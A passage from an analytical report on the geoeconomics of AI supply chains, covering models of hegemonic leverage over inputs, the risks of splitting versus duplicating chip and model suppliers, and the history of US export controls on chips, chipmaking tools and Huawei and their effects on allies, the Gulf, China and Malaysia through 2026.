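$$\text{Power}_{mn} = \log V_n(\mathcal{J}_n) - \log V_n^{o}(\mathcal{J}_n^{o})$$

$\mathcal{J}_n$ is the full set of inputs and $\mathcal{J}_n^{o}$ the set left after the cutoff. With standard assumptions about production, they can calculate this from trade data:

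$$\text{Power}_{mn} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\sum_{G}\Omega_{nG}\,\frac{1}{1-\varsigma_G}\log\!\left(1-\Omega_{nGR}+\Omega_{nGR}\,(1-\omega_{nGR_m})^{\frac{\varsigma_G-1}{\sigma_G-1}}\right)$$

*G* stands for one of two sectors, finance or everything else. The other symbols are:

- $\Omega_{nG}$, the share of the country's spending that goes to the sector;
- $\Omega_{nGR}$, the share of that spending that goes to foreign suppliers;
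- $\omega_{nGR_m}$, the share of the foreign spending that the hegemon controls;
- $\sigma_G$, the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers, which is higher when buyers can swap them more easily;
- $\varsigma_G$, the same for swaps between foreign and domestic suppliers;
- $\beta$, a measure of returns to scale, which they set at 0.8.

The most important part of the formula is the rise in the cost of foreign supplies when the hegemon withdraws. If the hegemon provided a share *w* of them and the elasticity is *s*, the cost rises by the factor $(1-w)^{-1/(s-1)}$. This is the paper's expression, with $\omega$ for *w* and $\sigma$ for *s*. In this calculation, the cost rises because buyers have to make do with products that suit them less well, not because the remaining suppliers raise their prices.

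| Share of foreign supply lost | Easy to replace (*s* = 6) | Harder (*s* = 3) | Very hard (*s* = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 10 | about 370 |

Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for everything else. Neither is an estimate for AI chips. They warn that broad sectors hide chokepoints such as particular semiconductors, and that economists disagree widely about these elasticities.

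The whole formula gives much smaller numbers than the table, because a country can turn to domestic suppliers and the input may be a small part of its spending. In 2019 the average country spent 5 percent of its total on finance, and 17 percent of that went abroad. A coalition of the United States and its allies, including the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, controlled 78 percent of the foreign part. If the coalition withdrew, the cost of foreign finance would rise sevenfold, but the formula puts the loss at only about 7 percent of profits. Losing all the coalition's other goods and services would cost about 10 percent. Foreign finance thus accounts for roughly two fifths of the coalition's power over the average country, although it makes up less than 1 percent of the country's spending.

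### Why a small alternative can help a lot

The table shows that a supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches a monopoly. At *s* = 3, reducing its share from 99 to 90 percent lowers the cost factor from 10 to 3.2, while reducing its share by the same nine points from 50 to 41 percent lowers the factor only from 1.4 to 1.3.

The new supplier gains little power. At the same elasticity, losing a supplier with a 10 percent share raises costs by only about 5 percent. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a small or medium-sized economy can withstand much of the coalition's pressure, without exposing itself to China, if an alternative provider has a tenth of the market. With their average figures, moving a dollar away from the coalition's finance reduces its power about 13 times as much as moving a dollar towards its other goods increases it. A country can therefore become much more secure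 by diversifying modestly in the right sectors, without changing most of its trade.

Clayton and colleagues use Russia as their example. The coalition's share of Russian imports of financial services was about 93 percent before 2014 and fell to about 84 percent as Russia prepared for further sanctions. They estimate that the coalition's financial power over Russia fell by roughly half. By their formula, the change in share alone would reduce that power by only about a third, and the rest of the fall comes from Russia spending less on foreign finance altogether. The data are weak. One series shows the coalition's share almost unchanged and another shows Russia's reported imports dropping to zero, and Clayton and colleagues accept that the evidence is inconclusive.

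The argument is harder to apply to chips because its formula assumes that a customer that loses its main supplier can buy as much as it wants from the others at the old price. A bank can probably send more payments through another network fairly soon, but Huawei cannot quickly make ten times as many AI chips. If Washington cut off several countries at once, they would all compete for the same limited supply. An alternative supplier with a 10 percent share protects a country only if that supplier has spare capacity and the country's software runs on its chips. Open-weight models meet these conditions much better, because anyone can copy them.

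A hegemon that understands this will try to stop small alternatives from growing. The main model has only one hegemon, but *The Great Game* (2026), by the same economists, adds a rival. It finds that when the two hegemons' exports are close substitutes, each tries to contain the other by limiting sales to it and demanding that other countries buy less from it, because a stronger rival would give those countries a better outside option. When the two care mostly about profit and little about power, they accommodate each other instead. If this is right, we should expect the United States to press hardest where Chinese products come closest to American or allied ones, as in telecoms equipment and AI models, so a government's fallback will come under the most pressure in the layers where it is a good substitute.

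### Splitting suppliers and duplicating them

Many governments talk of balancing their dependence by buying some layers from each rival. Whether this makes them safer depends partly on the odds of being cut off. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance of cutting a state off over some period, and the state's AI services need both chips and models to work.

| What the state buys | Cutoffs independent | Both cut off in 5% of cases | Both always cut off together |
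|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and models from one rival | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chips from one, models from the other | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Chips from both, models from one | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chips and models from both | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Splitting the layers between two rivals nearly doubles the risk of failure, because either rival can stop the whole system. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of cutting off supply, the system survives only when neither does, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. If the state has duplicates of both layers, the system fails only when both rivals cut off supply, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. Duplicating only one layer leaves the risk at 10 percent, the same as relying on a single rival, because the other layer can still fail.

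A second supplier is worth less when its supplies are likely to be interrupted at the same time as the first's, and in the last column it is worth nothing. A war over Taiwan, for example, could interrupt both American and Chinese supplies, and two chips that come from the same factory are hardly separate supplies.

The choice of suppliers can also change the chance of a cutoff. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships, so a chip supplier may punish a customer for its choice of model. If buying from the second rival raises the chance of a cutoff by the first from 10 to 30 percent, a split state fails 37 percent of the time and a state with full duplicates 3 percent. If the first rival is certain to retaliate, a state with full duplicates depends entirely on the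 second and fails 10 percent of the time.

Duplicates also cost money. If the two suppliers' cutoffs are independent, duplicates reduce the risk by nine percentage points, so if a failure would cost $10 billion, they are worth up to $900 million. If both rivals cut off supplies in 5 percent of cases, duplicates are worth up to $500 million. A government can spend less by duplicating only what its most important services need.

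The calculation treats every cutoff as immediate and complete, which overstates the danger for installed chips and downloaded models. If a state runs a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, its risk from cutoffs is therefore close to the 10 percent for the chips alone, rather than 19 percent, for as long as the current model is good enough.

### Sovereignty against openness: a planning model

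Governments also have to decide how much to spend on their own capacity and how open to remain. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, two researchers at the consultancy Accenture, treat this as a single planning problem and apply it to India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their sovereignty score *S* is a weighted sum of four capacities: data, computing, control of models, and the fit of AI with local languages and values. Spending on each capacity brings diminishing returns. Data and computing reinforce each other, because a country needs both to control its models. The planner divides a fixed budget among the four and chooses a level of openness *O*, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full integration, to maximise

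$$W = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,g\ln(1+kO) - \lambda pO$$

The weight on sovereignty is $\alpha$, the benefits of openness depend on *g* and *k*, and $\lambda p$ is the cost of exposure to foreign suppliers. Two rules follow. The government should spend until the last rupee adds equally to sovereignty in each area it funds, and it should open up until the benefit of a little more openness equals the extra exposure. The best level of openness is

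$$O^{*} = \frac{(1-\alpha)g}{\lambda p} - \frac{1}{k}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

Singh and Sengupta recommend that India match its spending on language data with computing time, so that neither goes unused. They also advise India to keep importing chips and taking part in open research, to run sensitive public services on machines in the country, and to write exit terms into cloud contracts. The Gulf states have more money and a stronger preference for sovereignty, but Singh and Sengupta still advise them to remain partly open. They cite the agreement between the Emirati company G42 and Microsoft, which comes with security assurances between the Emirati and American governments.

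The advice is sensible, but the model does little to support it. Singh and Sengupta assume most of the values and estimate none of them from data, and their conclusion that a middle level of openness suits most countries depends on those values. With $\alpha$ = 0.7, their figure for India, *g* = 1 and *k* = 2, an exposure cost of 0.4 gives an openness of 0.25, but the best choice is complete openness at a cost of 0.2 or less and none at 0.6 or more. A larger *k* widens the middle range. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.8 and the exposure cost stays at 0.4, the best openness falls to zero. The Gulf states' preference for sovereignty therefore pushes them towards isolation, and the case for openness there rests on the claim that assurances greatly reduce the exposure cost.

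Their spending threshold for India has a similar problem. They set it at 2.2 to 3.1 by taking estimates from 1987 of what it costs the economy to raise a rupee of public money, 1.54 to 2.17 rupees, and dividing them by 0.7. But their sovereignty score runs from 0 to 1 and has no value in rupees, so an official cannot tell whether a programme passes the threshold.

The model also leaves out the suppliers. Exposure is a single cost, whether a country buys everything from one rival or keeps duplicates from both, and openness does not build domestic capacity. In this model, an Indian data centre full of imported Nvidia chips raises the sovereignty score without adding exposure.

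## Telecoms equipment, chips and chipmaking tools, 2018 to 2024

Huawei, which makes phones and mobile network equipment, was the first Chinese supplier that the United States pressed its allies to give up. In 2018 operators around the world were choosing suppliers for fifth-generation (5G) networks, and Huawei was among the market leaders. American officials argued that Beijing could use the equipment to spy, which Huawei denied. Allied governments that wanted both trade with China and close intelligence ties with the United States could no longer satisfy both countries.

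### Who kept Huawei

Australia blocked Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, Japan effectively shut it out soon afterwards, and New Zealand turned down one operator's plan to use it. Britain and Canada were still undecided in 2019, according to Communications Today's *Globe Trotting*. Both later banned the company, as did the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

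In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of the network. In May the United States barred chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. British security officials concluded that they could not vouch for equipment built with replacement chips. The government gave this as its reason in July, when it ordered operators to remove Huawei from their public 5G networks by the end of 2027.

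The European Union issued a common "5G Toolbox" in 2020 but left decisions to its members, which weighed politics, cost and technology very differently (Rühlig, 2025). According to TeleGeography's *Chinese Checkers*, only Denmark, Sweden, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had full bans on Chinese equipment when the EU began to consider a compulsory one. None of the five has a military dispute with China, but all look to the United States for help against Russia. They may have acted more from fear of losing American protection than from fear of China.

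Germany, Rühlig's main case, delayed acting until July 2024, when it gave operators until the end of 2026 to remove Chinese parts from the network's core and until 2029 to replace Chinese management software elsewhere. This leaves most of the antennas in place. Many other countries kept both Chinese and Western suppliers. Even in South Korea, an American ally and home to the rival equipment maker Samsung, the operator LG Uplus built part of its 5G network with Huawei.

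### How the chip controls work

The United States asked other governments not to buy telecoms equipment from a Chinese company, but for chips it restricted what anyone could sell to China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued rules that restrict these sales in three main ways.

1. **Chips.** Exporters need a licence to send China AI chips above a performance threshold, or computers that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets a "presumption of denial" for most applications, so BIS will normally refuse.
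2. **Factories.** Exporters need a licence for any item under American jurisdiction if they know that it will go to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. That covers logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers.
3. **People.** American citizens and companies need a licence to support such plants, even if no American product is involved.

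BIS put the rules into force before the public could comment on them, partly to stop buyers from stockpiling, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), an audit for Congress. Companies still found ways around them. The 2022 threshold applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia cut the connection speed of its best chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. BIS later conceded that chips of this kind offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

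In October 2023 BIS removed connection speed from the test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new limit on performance density, meaning computing power relative to the chip's size. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes two other changes that affected countries outside China. Exporters now needed a licence to sell controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was, so a Chinese firm could no longer order through a subsidiary in Singapore without one. BIS also required licences for exports to more countries that it thought might be passing chips on, including the United Arab Emirates, although it presumed that it would approve most applications.

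Nvidia responded with another set of weaker chips for China, including the H20. But it had already sold the H800 there, and DeepSeek later used that chip to train its R1 model. R1's release in January 2025 surprised investors, and American technology shares fell sharply.

### Goods made abroad

American law reaches much of this trade through the foreign direct product rule, under which a product made abroad by a foreign company can still need an American licence. For AI chips, the 2022 version applies when two conditions hold:

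1. The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.
2. The seller knows that the chip is going to China, or into a part or computer that is.

A Taiwanese factory that uses American etching machines to make an AI chip for a Chinese designer needs a licence from Washington, even if no American company takes part in the sale and the chip never enters the United States. The designer may need one too, because the 2022 rules also cover chip designs that leave China if a Chinese company created them with American software. Factories comply because they could otherwise lose the American machines and software they need to stay in business.

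The rule that led Britain to change its position in 2020 was an earlier version aimed only at Huawei. Huawei still got AI chips from TSMC by using other design firms as fronts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The rule depends on what a seller knows, so a customer with a convincing cover story can get around it.

The rule was also a poor substitute for cooperation over chipmaking tools, which the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all make. An American official acknowledged to Reuters in 2022 that the controls would become less effective unless other countries joined. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) found that allies' laws generally had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, but did allow them to control advanced chips and tools that were not on international lists. When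 an ally did not follow Washington, a lack of will or enforcement staff was usually at least as much the reason as a lack of legal power.

### The Netherlands and ASML

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. It sells only about 40 of the most advanced ones a year, at $220 million or more each, according to *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026). It also sells deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of which can produce 7-nanometre chips by printing the same layer several times, though this is slower and wastes more chips.

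The Netherlands relied on China as a customer and on the United States for military protection. ASML also needed American parts, including light sources built in San Diego. The Dutch government first gave way to Washington on EUV machines. In January 2020 EFE's *El tira y afloja entre China y Trump arrastra a ASML* reported that the government had been holding up an export licence for China since the previous summer because of pressure from the Trump administration. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

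After talks with Washington and Tokyo, the Dutch government next restricted DUV machines. From September 2023 it required export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion models (which print through a film of water), the NXT:2000 and above. In October BIS extended controls to sales of two older models to advanced Chinese plants, on the basis that the machines contain American parts. The Dutch government also revoked part of a licence it had already granted. In January 2024 ASML told investors that it expected no licences that year to ship the NXT:2000 and above to China, and Mint's *US-China tech war* puts the expected loss at 10 to 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in China.

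China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, was among the officials who warned US allies against joining the controls. Three days after the Dutch government published its 2023 rules, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, would require licences. Beijing did not single out the Netherlands, and the Dutch kept their rules. Chinese chipmakers had good reason to avoid a complete break with ASML, because no other company could sell them equally good machines.

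The restrictions stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, but China still provided 33 percent of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Some of those sales came from buyers' fear of further controls, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. By the third quarter of 2026, China's share of ASML's machine sales had fallen to 23 percent.

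In return, the Dutch government gained some control over the process. From September 2024, ASML applied to The Hague rather than Washington for licences for the two older models. Dutch officials could then judge each case and deal with Beijing as the government responsible, though this did not necessarily make a sale easier.

That control is not secure. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions or have Washington impose them through the foreign direct product rule. It would also stop ASML from servicing the more than 300 machines already in China. Without maintenance, the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. A buyer can therefore lose the use of a DUV machine after the sale much more easily than the use of an AI chip. ASML's finance chief said a full servicing ban could cut the company's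 revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

*ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, by Bakolia, reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026, "We will not simply be told what to do." American lawmakers were then considering adding the bill to the annual defence spending act. Sim and colleagues explain that an EUV monopoly does not settle such disputes in the Netherlands' favour because ASML has only a few major customers and could not survive cutting off a key market, and because Washington could retaliate in defence or finance, where the Dutch are weaker. The Dutch record counts against the idea that great powers treat owners of chokepoints gently, since ASML's position is what drew American demands as early as 2019.

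### South Korea's plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix were exposed in a different way, because they had built part of their production in China. Samsung makes 40 percent of its NAND memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes 40 percent of its DRAM in Wuxi and 30 percent of its NAND in Dalian, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. These plants rely heavily on etching tools from the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research. South Korea also depends on the United States for its defence, while Chinese buyers took more than half of its chip exports in 2024, according to Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026).

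The October 2022 rules could have stopped the plants from upgrading, since much of modern memory production falls under the DRAM and NAND limits. But BIS would consider applications case by case for plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. The companies then received a series of permissions.

| Date | Permission | What the companies could count on |
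|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | One-year authorisation | American tools for existing plants for 12 months |
| October 2023 | Validated End-User status | Approved tools without individual licences, with no end date |
| September 2025 | BIS announces the end of that status | Four months' notice, to 31 December |
| January 2026 | Annual licences | Approved tools for the year, with renewal uncertain |

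BIS created the Validated End-User programme in 2007. Once BIS approves a plant, American suppliers can ship listed items there without applying for a licence each time. This reduced the Korean companies' paperwork and, more importantly, let them plan. They still could not put the best equipment in China. SK Hynix had hoped to use EUV machines in Wuxi, but American officials opposed it.

Tran treats the waivers as a success for hedging, arguing that Seoul used its importance to both powers to delay a commitment and that the waivers gave the companies time to absorb the shock and move capital in stages. The companies gained time but did not use it to leave China, which has about the same share of their memory production as before the controls. Samsung's investment in Xi'an rose 68 percent in 2025, to 465.4 billion won ($334 million), and SK Hynix doubled its spending in Wuxi. SK Hynix's second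 Dalian plant, unfinished for years, is due to start production in 2027 and raise the site's capacity by about half.

Samsung and SK Hynix have a commercial reason to upgrade their Chinese plants. AI data centres need so much memory that even older products now earn high margins, and Samsung expects no meaningful increase in its capacity before 2028. Both companies are increasing equipment spending through 2027 while their access to Western tools becomes less predictable, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026). They may be upgrading partly because they can still get permission. Samsung confirmed in October 2026 that it was modernising its plants in close cooperation with Washington, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026).

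South Korea kept its chip production in China but gave up certainty about its future. The United States needs Korean memory chips, which probably helps explain why it replaced the waivers with annual licences rather than refusing permission. But it can let a licence lapse without issuing a new rule, and the companies are investing in plants that will need American tools long after each licence expires.

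### The United Arab Emirates and G42

The Emirates had money, energy and a government that wanted the country to become an AI power, but no chokepoint comparable to ASML or Korean memory. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, led the effort. It used Huawei hardware, had a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and worked with Chinese companies on Covid-19 tests and vaccine trials. It needed AI chips and access to leading models from the United States.

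American officials worried that Chinese firms could reach advanced technology through G42. BIS's 2023 licence requirement covered the Emirates, which gave these officials leverage because Washington could now withhold chips that G42 needed for its plans. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 it had also sold its investments in Chinese companies.

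Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 had therefore exchanged its dependence on China for a deeper dependence on the United States, with one company, Microsoft, as its investor, cloud provider and main route to chips.

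The agreement did not guarantee a supply of chips. In December 2024 Axios reported that the United States had approved exports to a Microsoft-run facility in the Emirates, on condition that Microsoft kept out people from countries under American arms embargoes. Any expansion would need further approval, and the larger Gulf chip agreements came only in 2025. Chatham House argues that the Emirates aligned from a position of strength and won privileged access, but calls alignment a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to supply. G42 made alignment harder to reverse by selling its Chinese holdings and removing its Chinese equipment.

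The UAE chose differently in telecoms and AI chips. Its telecoms operators kept using Huawei, although Washington had made this an obstacle to selling the country F-35 fighter jets, and Abu Dhabi suspended talks on the sale in December 2021. Two years later G42 gave up Chinese hardware to secure American AI chips. The difference fits the idea that countries stop hedging one layer of technology at a time, when a supplier demands exclusivity and can enforce it. Substitutes also matter, since other advanced fighters were for sale but there was no good replacement for Nvidia's chips in large quantities.

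### What governments had learned by the end of 2024

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced its third major set of chip controls in just over two years. According to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), these covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three software tools, and added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled goods. They also restricted high-bandwidth memory, including memory made in South Korea. The United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools containing any American-origin chip. Since American machines help make nearly every chip, Allen and Goldston conclude that nearly all chips now count as American under this rule.

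The new controls also rewarded cooperation by exempting the Netherlands and Japan, which had written restrictions of their own, from the wider rule on tools. South Korea was not exempt. Matching American policy was the surest way for governments to keep licensing decisions at home, but this meant refusing Chinese customers in their own name and taking the blame from Beijing.

The allies had also seen how much Washington needed them. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that month that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. This gave allies some influence over the details of a control, as the Dutch had shown, but much less over whether there would be one. Companies had to make investments lasting a decade or more under rules that changed roughly once a year.

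China responded on 3 December by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also forbade companies in other countries from passing Chinese-origin supplies on to American buyers. A European or Korean manufacturer could now have to check with the American government before selling a chip to China, and with the Chinese government before selling one of these metals to the United States.

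## Chip access by country, 2025 and 2026

Before 2025 most countries could buy as many advanced AI chips as Nvidia would sell them. Exporters needed a licence to sell to about 40 countries, by the count in The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration issued a rule that covered every country.

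### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers.

1. The United States and 18 allies could import chips almost without limit. The allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
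2. Most other countries, from Poland and Israel to India and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap.
3. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal.

A company's tier also depended on where its parent had its headquarters, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Germany gained nothing from its address.

The cap was measured in total processing performance (TPP), a score of a chip's raw computing speed. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice that if its government gave Washington assurances, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), converts the basic cap into about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip. About 13,000 of Nvidia's newer, faster GB300s would have used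 up the same cap.

Three kinds of purchase fell outside the cap:

- Any middle-tier buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- A middle-tier company could apply for its own allowance in a given country, which would rise from about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027. It had to meet strict security requirements and show that it was cutting its supply chain's ties to China.
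- A company from the first tier could get a single authorisation to build abroad. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) sets out the limits: at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first tier and 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep half at home.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for approved companies would not count towards a country's cap. The cap of 50,000 therefore applied only to companies that had not accepted American terms, and a country could host many more chips. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia without using any of Malaysia's allocation. A middle-tier government that wanted more computing power could either host American companies or have its own companies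 meet American conditions, including conditions on Chinese equipment.

The rule also controlled model weights, a model's trained parameters, for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations, about ten times the computing used to train GPT-4, would require a licence. BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient was headquartered outside the first tier. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips, which in Gibson Dunn's reading meant nearly every closed model of that size.

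The American control exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one, so a Chinese developer could have narrowed the control's scope by releasing a stronger open-weight model. CSIS expected the exemption to push middle-tier developers towards publishing their models, which would have helped China, the largest contributor of open-weight models.

### Objections and rescission

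The rule split the European Union's single market, giving ten members free access to chips, capping sixteen and putting Cyprus in the bottom tier with China. The European Commission protested on the day of publication that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland and the Baltic states were capped despite their strong support for American security policy. CSIS infers that Washington wanted partners whose export enforcement matched its own, so an alliance alone was not enough for the first tier.

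Malaysia stood to lose the most. Its data centres drew 100 megawatts in 2023, and CSIS, using industry data, projected that they would draw about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. Some middle-tier countries would have gained, including the United Arab Emirates, which already needed a licence for every purchase and, with its Microsoft agreement, was well placed to win the larger company allowances.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the rule a two-tier world order that was very unlikely to work, and CSIS predicted that middle-tier countries would build a more modest AI stack of their own. Nobody could test these forecasts because companies never had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule. In a statement quoted by Kharon, it said the rule had damaged relations with dozens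 of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status".

The department had announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the regulation in place. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was also a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress. BIS repealed most of the original rule only on 19 November 2026. For 18 months, buyers in the middle tier had to rely on officials not enforcing the caps on their purchases.

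### The Gulf agreements

Two weeks before the May announcement, CNAS (2025) advised Washington to keep cap-like limits on chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which it thought could take the lead from the United States. President Trump instead offered both countries large quantities of chips during a visit to the Gulf that month.

The Emirati agreement centred on a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would largely operate. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent diversion of the chips, and invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, Humain, announced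 an order for 18,000 GB300s, the first of several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. G42 had already given up Chinese hardware, and Humain's chief executive said his company would not buy from Huawei.

Permission came slowly and for much smaller amounts. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 133,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion, subject to security and reporting requirements. That is more than twice the basic cap for a whole country under the Diffusion Rule, but only about half of the 270,000 H100s the rule would have allowed a single approved company by the end of 2026. The Emirates did not obviously gain from the change, at least in its first six months, though approval under the old rule was not certain.

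American law keeps licence details confidential, so most public figures are for chips that Washington has promised or authorised, and far fewer may be installed. Microsoft gave a rare count of actual holdings in November 2025. It had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s in the Emirates, or roughly 7,000 H100s, and licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. Its holdings were tiny compared with 500,000 new chips a year. Microsoft also owned the chips, so Washington could exert control over them through an American company as well as through Abu Dhabi.

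The administration then tried to turn such bargains into a programme. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and federal agencies can help finance the sale. The Commerce Department invited proposals on 16 March 2026. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a dual approach in which Washington tightens access to chips while exporting complete systems and the security standards that go with them. A government that accepts such a package gets its chips and models from the same country, which makes it harder to hedge by getting them from different countries.

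### China and Nvidia

The United States restricts chip sales to China more than to any other country, and since 2025 the Chinese government has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

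Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this strategy, in which a hegemon makes its product attractive so that customers neglect the alternative. It also predicts a response like China's. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials urged Chinese companies not to buy the chip. In September the regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

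On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, as Pillsbury recounts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The seller must certify that the sale will not divert factory capacity from American customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The conditions in the Federal Register also limit shipments of each chip to China to half of those to American users, so China's allowance will stop growing once American buyers move on to newer chips.

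The fee raises legal problems because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute restricts charges for licences. Congressional Research Service (2026) examined these problems in March. A tariff on imported advanced chips, introduced in the same week as the new policy, offers a way around them. The H200 comes from Taiwan, so a chip that enters the United States for testing can incur the tariff before it goes on to China.

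Beijing was slow to admit Nvidia's H200 chips. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officers were turning them away, and two weeks later that the government had approved a first batch for a few large companies. In late February Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow imports.

This policy leaves China short of computing power because Huawei cannot fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, an American export-control official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei still had dies that TSMC had made for Huawei's front companies, but even these were far below Nvidia's output. Beijing is accepting that shortage now to give Huawei a market, much like the government in the model that subsidises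 a worse domestic alternative. Chinese companies, which bear much of the burden, found another way to use Nvidia's chips.

### Malaysia between Nvidia and Huawei

As American controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips because data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the hardware, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia by 2027. The boom also attracted American investment, including a $4.3 billion partnership between Nvidia and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL and $6.5 billion planned by Oracle.

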